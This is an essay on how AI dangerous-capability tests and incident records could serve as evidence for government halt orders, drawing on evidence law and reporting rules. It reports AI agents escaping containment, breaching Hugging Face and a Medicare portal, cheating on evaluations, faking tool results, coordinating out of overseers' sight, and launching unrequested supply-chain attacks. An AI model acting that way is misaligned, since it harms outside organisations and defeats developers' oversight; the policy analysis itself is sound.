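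A low success rate can still matter. At 7%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts on a real network may alert its owner, whereas The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, but its results also have limits. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Every run had this advantage, so repeating the test did not correct for it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows'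 built-in protections, and that no security team was watching for intruders.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agency thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That judgment would be valuable evidence of what the models could do outside the test, but it relies on the agency's knowledge of real networks, which AISI's test could not provide. The NCSC also expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so halting one model might only delay the spread of that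 ability.

Another test of GPT-6 Astra had less alarming results. The security company Irregular had the model attack real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones, although it found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The two sets of results are compatible because the targets were different, but an official who had seen only one set could easily misjudge the model.

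### Attacks nobody asked for

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. AISI has also tested whether models attack without being told to. In a simulation it reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

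It is less clear why Astra did this. The model often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could argue that the model misunderstood an ambiguous answer. But after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

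AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could have made it attack more freely because it thought nothing was real, or behave better because it suspected that someone was watching. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would try the same thing outside a simulation. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result does not show that OpenAI's safeguards would fail.

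OpenAI's own tests of browsing and office work produced the opposite ranking, with Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both rankings could be right, since a model that rarely takes such actions when handling email may take them often in a hacking exercise. Officials should therefore not treat 29.2% as a general measure of how often Astra misbehaves.

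### Three scores from one test

A model can also pass a test by cheating, for instance by finding the answers instead of doing the task. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat. Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often did not admit it afterwards, so testers need to check the record of what a model did before they accept a high score.

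METR (2026), a research nonprofit, could not get a reliable score for Sol because of cheating. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR bases the length on how long the task takes a skilled person. In one of the software tasks, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

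| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In a dispute over a halt order, the government could cite 270 hours and the developer 11.3 hours, both from the same data. METR considered neither figure robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

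METR signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. An official who wants to rely on such an evaluation should still get the underlying data, not just the published summary.

When a model breaks the rules of a test to find hidden answers, the cheating may matter more to an emergency finding than the score. It shows that the model has some ability to get around restrictions, whether or not it could have done the task honestly.

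### What one alarming result is worth

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous (9 ÷ 108).

If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous in the sense the tests measure rises to 45%, about what judges mean by probable cause. A third such result raises it to 88%, well above judges' average figure for clear and convincing evidence. The chance that the model causes a catastrophe would usually be lower.

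Real tests are rarely independent, because they tend to share faults. Two teams may use similar software to run the model, or leave out the same defences. Suppose the second test flags 80% of the harmless models that the first test wrongly flagged, and 95% of the dangerous models that the first test correctly flagged. A second positive result then raises the chance of danger from 8% to only about 10%, rather than to the 45% that independent tests would give.

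Testers can make results more independent by removing a source of error they suspect the results share. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than Sol on the new set, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the first score.

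The answer also depends on the starting estimate. If one model in 10 is dangerous instead of one in 100, a single positive result raises the chance that the tested model is dangerous to 50% instead of 8%. Nobody has a sound basis for choosing between these figures for frontier models, so two officials could disagree about a halt because they started from different guesses. An official should state her starting estimate in the written finding so that others can challenge it.

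### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Once testers have ruled out cheating and setup errors, a success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure may simply reflect weak elicitation, such as too little time, poor tools or bad instructions.

AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on each task in its narrower cyber tests, so it can compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. An official who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could not solve the sixth task.

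A few failed attempts also do not rule out rare successes. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time, but an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That was the position in January 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview or Astra.

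Checking whether a model mentions the test is not a reliable way to tell whether it recognises the test. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

These problems can make a negative result much weaker evidence that a model is safe. With the accurate test described above, a negative result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to 0.1%. If poor elicitation means that the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, a negative result lowers that chance only to 0.8%.

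A result that shows no clear benefit from AI can still be informative, especially when researchers test people as well as models. AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether such abilities help beginners do laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

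The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on written questions does not guarantee that it can make a novice competent in the laboratory, but weaker evidence that models are safe. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, the results are consistent with AI raising the completion rate by as much as six percentage points, which would nearly double it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers used models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model released at the end of 2026.

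### What a trial court would ask

Under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model, so the government would probably have to present test results under the Federal Rules of Evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help whoever decides the facts, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods to the facts of the case. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements.

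The main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check whether an expert's method is scientifically sound, and suggested several factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other experts have reviewed and published it;
- how often it gives wrong answers;
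- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it.

AISI's network tests would do fairly well on most of these. Other researchers can build similar ranges, and AISI publishes its token limits and success rates. The weak point is the error rate. Statisticians can calculate the uncertainty in 3 successes out of 10, but nobody knows how often a model that solves such a range would also cause a catastrophe. To measure that, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous.

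The *Daubert* factors are flexible, and falling short on one does not automatically exclude an expert. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is a larger problem for the government. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions, because a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

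A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI tests. She might let an expert testify that Astra broke into a simulated network in every completed run, but not that it would therefore cause $1 billion in damage. The government would need other witnesses to explain how real networks differ, who might attack them and what a successful attack would cost.

The rules on admitting evidence might matter less in practice than they appear to. Judges tend to be less strict about expert evidence when there is no jury to mislead, and they can consider material that would be inadmissible at trial when deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction. A judge hearing an urgent application could admit a doubtful test result and give it little weight.

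### Evidence from a machine with no expert

Rule 702's reliability requirements apply to expert witnesses. A party that offers a machine's output without an expert usually has to show only that the output is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). Proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to machine-generated evidence if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet them.

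A log of the commands a model typed during an AI evaluation is a record of what happened, and a court would probably treat it much like security camera footage. But testers often use a second AI model to judge whether the first succeeded or cheated, and that judgment resembles an expert opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording would separate such judgments from logs more clearly than "machine-generated evidence" does.

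The proposal has stalled. A federal advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment. The Justice Department dissented, arguing that existing rules were enough, and other critics feared that the rule would cover routine evidence or force parties to hire expensive experts. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were close to shelving the project. For now, the simplest way for the government to avoid a dispute is to call the people who ran the test as witnesses.

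### What an agency may rely on

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would make the finding and could use material that a trial court might exclude, because the Federal Rules of Evidence apply to courts, not agencies. Even in a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive "any oral or documentary evidence", although the agency should leave out what is irrelevant or repetitive. Many exclusionary rules exist to protect jurors from unreliable material, which agency officials are supposed to have enough expertise to judge for themselves.

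In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), a man claimed disability benefits for a back injury, and the government relied on written reports by doctors who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that the reports could be substantial evidence even though they were hearsay, partly because the man could have summoned the doctors but didn't. A written evaluation by METR or AISI could support a halt order in the same way.

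*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) is even closer to the problem of confidential AI tests. An expert testified about how many jobs a former construction worker could still do but refused to hand over the private surveys behind her figures. The Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony, though it said such a refusal could make an expert less believable. By analogy, the Secretary might be able to rely on a tester who would not disclose the exact questions, but the developer would have a good argument for giving the result less weight.

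Under these cases, an agency still may not rely on bad science. An order issued after a formal hearing must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", and some appeals courts have said that the spirit of *Daubert* applies to agencies even though the rule itself does not.

### What published methods would add

The METR result is a strong reason to publish the test methods that the FRONTIER Act leaves optional. If the method had specified in advance how to count cheating, neither side could have chosen the figure it preferred. A good method would also set the number of runs, the token budget and the minimum elicitation effort, and require someone to check the transcripts. At least two teams should run the tests separately, with different software and test networks, so that their results are closer to independent.

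Such tests can be quick and cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs would therefore cost about $2,000 and, even if testers ran them one after another, take about eight days, well within the 45 days of a provisional order. But AISI needed five months to build the range, so the government would have to prepare its tests before an emergency.

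If the department published the questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not. It could instead publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do, but it would have to replace them often. The outcome of AISI's prediction about Zero Energy suggests that even a test designed to last a year may become too easy within months.

Regular testing would also give officials a baseline. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese developers test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals to provide early warning of an emergency. They describe a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A halt law could use a similar structure, allowing a provisional order after one verified success but requiring several independent successes for a final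 order.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Developers could not release a system until they had shown that they complied with the programme. If compliance came to mean passing dangerous-capability tests, developers would benefit from low scores and have little reason to elicit a model's full ability. The government would then need to do the elicitation itself or pay someone other than the developer to do it.

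## Incidents outside the test environment

A test leaves officials guessing whether a model would do the same thing on a real network, and whether it would do so unprompted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing did both when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.)

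An official who uses a test score to predict a catastrophe has to establish five claims. A real incident can establish three of them at once: the model can do the task, it can do it outside a test, and it will sometimes act on its own. An incident is weaker evidence for the other two, that the safeguards on a public product would fail and that the harm would reach the size set by the statute.

### What happened at Hugging Face

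OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. From 8 July, agents got onto the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. By 13 July, they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

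OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

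The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents given these targets looked for a way to fool the scorer. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

The agents did not need to attack anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which OpenAI had never set it up to do. An official who had considered only what the agents stood to gain would not have predicted the attack.

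### How sure the investigators were

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read everything, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the material, although it was one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

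The researchers' count of agents is fairly reliable. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

The motive is less certain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that understanding the scorer was a stronger motive. In a report published the same day, OpenAI still said the agents attacked partly because they believed Hugging Face might hold solutions. Different agents may have had different aims, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The difference may not matter much for an emergency finding, because on either account the agents broke into another company's systems to get a better score.

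A larger gap is that OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The second question is close to the one the Secretary of Commerce would have to answer.

### Would the FRONTIER Act have allowed a halt?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exclusion for testing. The agents' conduct fits two of the bill's categories: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The dispute would be about whether there was a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the bill requires.

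The government could argue that many organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, so anyone who controls its systems might be able to harm thousands of others. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the live software. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

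The government could also show that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. A monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it because they considered that unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made fixes and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

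OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get information and had no reason to destroy anything. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards on the public version of Sol would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this.

The bill would allow a narrow order restricting OpenAI's internal use of the research model, and the evidence seems strong enough to support one. The evidence for taking Sol away from the public is much weaker.

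Timing would have been the government's main difficulty. An order has to name the developer and the model, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without identifying OpenAI's agents as the attackers. OpenAI identified them on 20 July and stopped the active ExploitGym runs. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The risk was therefore arguably over within five days of the source being identified.

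The government could answer that the danger extended beyond one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the internal system. OpenAI's pause was also voluntary, and an order would have made it binding. But the U.S. House of Representatives' text requires the Secretary to lift an order once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, so a convincing repair would have ended the order.

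### Was it a "covered incident"?

The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing would be the first obstacle to finding an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to this incident would apparently not trigger the emergency power. But *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems the incident caused.

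OpenAI could point out that it had turned off the safeguards only for testing. The government could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment, that Hugging Face never agreed to take part, and that nobody structured what the agents did there.

The government could also rely on conduct during training, which may not count as testing. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed. That incident would be a much less serious basis for a shutdown.

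Even without the exclusion, the incident would have to fit one of the bill's four categories. The closest is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI could argue that it wanted the agents to get a high score and that only their methods were unintended. The finding about motive helps the government because fooling the scorer is further from the assigned task than looking for answers.

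The concealment category fits less well. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool commands or results that agents had faked. All the examples that investigators found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about deceiving an automated scorer, not people. A court might not accept a scorer as a "monitoring mechanism", especially one the agents had imagined.

Congress could fix the exclusion by ending it when a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. Ordinary red-teaming would remain exempt.

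### From a near miss to a catastrophe

A near miss can accurately warn of a later accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that the same mistake at higher power could be far worse, but the company did not alert other plants. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events melted about half the core at Three Mile Island.

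The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses such near misses, which it calls accident precursors. Its analysts calculate how likely the remaining protections were to fail too, given the failures that happened. They call a precursor significant if the chance of core damage was at least one in 1,000.

The method can also overestimate risk. The programme's first study, published in 1982, estimated roughly two to four severe accidents for every 1,000 years of reactor operation. Even the lower rate predicts about eight severe accidents in 4,000 reactor-years, but American reactors have since run for longer than that without one. Safety improvements after Three Mile Island explain some of the difference, but the industry argued at the time that the estimate was much too high.

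The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face attack. The invented odds in the example about test results gave about a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. If the attack makes the first three claims nearly certain, that chance rises to about 2% (0.2 × 0.1). But the attack provides little evidence about the last two figures. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 18%.

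If $1 trillion is at stake and a halt costs $100 million a day, a 0.2% risk justifies a halt of about three weeks, and an 18% risk justifies one of several years. A short halt is therefore justified despite the uncertainty, but the case for a long one depends on guesses. An order covering only the research model would have cost far less, because that model had no customers.

Nuclear analysts can estimate rather than guess because they have failure records for pumps and valves, but no one has comparable records of how often an AI agent that breaks into a system goes on to damage it.

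### One vivid event or a trend

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. By 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu was describing unauthorised hacks by AI models as already under way, according to his office (2026). One event is enough to call something a warning shot, but a claim about frequency needs more evidence. If an event happens once in a year, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

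The 700 agents read the same messages and gave each other assignments, so one agent's decision influenced many others, and they do not count as 700 separate pieces of evidence. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack once it began, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never used the board.

Similar incidents elsewhere are better evidence of a pattern. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. The UK's AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access. OpenAI has said incidents involving AISI and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

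AISI's result is especially useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Counting runs is better than counting the 19 actions, since actions in the same run may have a common cause. The 8% figure covers all unsanctioned actions in that test, so it does not measure the rate of attacks as serious as the one on Hugging Face.

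The other disclosures lack such a denominator. Anthropic's came nine days after OpenAI's, so the cluster of reports that summer may partly reflect when companies started looking. NASA similarly warns that the confidential reports it collects from pilots can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

Incidents at several organisations make it less likely that one company's carelessness explains them all. But they all happened during tests, so they are better evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their models during testing than that the models would attack anyone in ordinary use. They would therefore support restricting risky testing more readily than withdrawing a product.

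### What makes an incident record usable as proof

Since 2017 the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party authenticate copied electronic data with a written certification. An expert usually compares hash values, which are computed from a file's contents and change if anyone alters the file. A match shows that the copy is the same as the original, but not that the original was accurate.

That distinction matters when an AI system may have tampered with its own records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to have materially altered the board but could not rule it out. A court would probably admit such a record and let the developer argue about its weight. Developers could avoid most of the problem by sending logs immediately to storage that agents cannot reach.

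Stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. OpenAI wiped and rebuilt compromised machines and locked away the research model. Those were sensible precautions, but they prevented outside investigators from running the model to check whether it would do the same thing again. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records. A halt law should also require them to copy affected systems before rebuilding those systems, and to keep a copy of the model that investigators can test in isolation.

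The evidence connecting OpenAI to the attack is unusually strong because two companies held matching records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI system and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

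An order against a particular model needs evidence of that model's conduct. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and other Sol agents retrieved private data. These facts implicate Sol directly, whereas the total of 700 agents mostly reflects what the research model did.

Outside investigators also need to choose their own evidence. OpenAI initially gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then substantially revised their report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so readers cannot repeat most of the analysis. A second team with the same data and a different AI model could at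 least check the counts.

The investigators stood by their conclusions, but they admitted that the risk of companies no longer inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can subpoena records and does not need an airline's invitation. Federal law also bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Congress could give AI investigators similar powers and protections while still letting the Secretary use their findings to support a halt.

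Investigators would have to work quickly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the Secretary had issued a provisional order on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role, and OpenAI had requested a hearing the next day, she would have had to decide by 21 August, five days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. She would have done best to rely on the facts that both companies' records confirmed and leave the question of the agents' motives for the final order.

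## Developers' reports and insiders' testimony

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, but Australia's government did not detect an earlier one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. The government found out in September, when OpenAI emailed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

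Most evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer, which keeps the logs, controls the unreleased models and usually decides which outsiders may test them. Searching the records is also a huge job. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Australian one. No official could repeat that search within the 45 days of a provisional order, so she depends on what the developer reports and what its employees are willing to tell her.

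### What developers have to report

California's reporting law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

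| Rules | What a developer must report | Initial deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour); harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
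| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Much the same as SB 53, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

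The three American texts shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority.

The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, under internal procedures such as those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under both state laws, a model's deception counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is largely a matter of opinion. California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York's deadline leaves less room for that argument, because the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. In Europe, the developer must judge whether its model was involved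 in the harm, although under the code a reasonable suspicion is enough.

How these laws define a reportable incident matters more than their deadlines. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so neither state law would have required a report. The FRONTIER Act probably would, because it covers any "loss of control". But it does not define the phrase, and OpenAI could argue that it still controlled an agent it could switch off. Neither the state laws nor the bill's reporting section would require a developer to tell the victim.

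An official who has to predict harm would learn more from a developer's risk assessments than from its incident reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of these assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's office has to agree to any change of schedule. But each developer chooses its own danger levels and tests, and neither state automatically receives the full assessment.

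An outside check would help, but California's legislators dropped a proposal to require one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but CSIS found that the final text made outside evaluation optional.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since August 2026. It can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can therefore act on the reports it receives, whereas California's emergency office would have to pass its reports to the federal government before the Secretary of Commerce could use them.

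### How the Medicare report arrived

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails that a minister released in November to reconstruct OpenAI's delay in notifying Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days after the internal record and 84 days after the breach.

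The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Early reports contain more mistakes, but both state laws let a developer amend its first report. An official could use the early report to open an inquiry or support a provisional order, then wait for the amended report before issuing a final order.

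Publishing a flaw before the victim has fixed it helps other attackers, which gives a developer a reason to delay telling the public but not to delay warning the victim privately. OpenAI's disclosure policy puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Officials also have to check what the developer tells them. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Eight days later, a briefing for the Australian minister repeated this in similar words, while the agency was still searching its logs to see whether OpenAI's account was complete. In October, *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, published by the Portuguese outlet Dinheiro Vivo, listed credentials among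 the things the agent had consulted. That is a single report and may be wrong. The agency's logs are better evidence than either the report or OpenAI's account.

### A developer's own words as evidence

If a developer reports that its model is dangerous, the government will want to use the report against the developer. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's own statements, which lawyers traditionally call admissions. The rule covers a company's official statements and what its employees say about matters within their jobs while they work there.

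The speaker does not need to have witnessed the event. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), a family claimed that a wolf named Sophie had bitten their small son. The employee who kept her was not there, but he left his boss a note saying that Sophie had bitten a child. The trial judge excluded the note because its writer had no first-hand knowledge, and the jury found for the defendants. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the family could use the note against both the employee and the centre.

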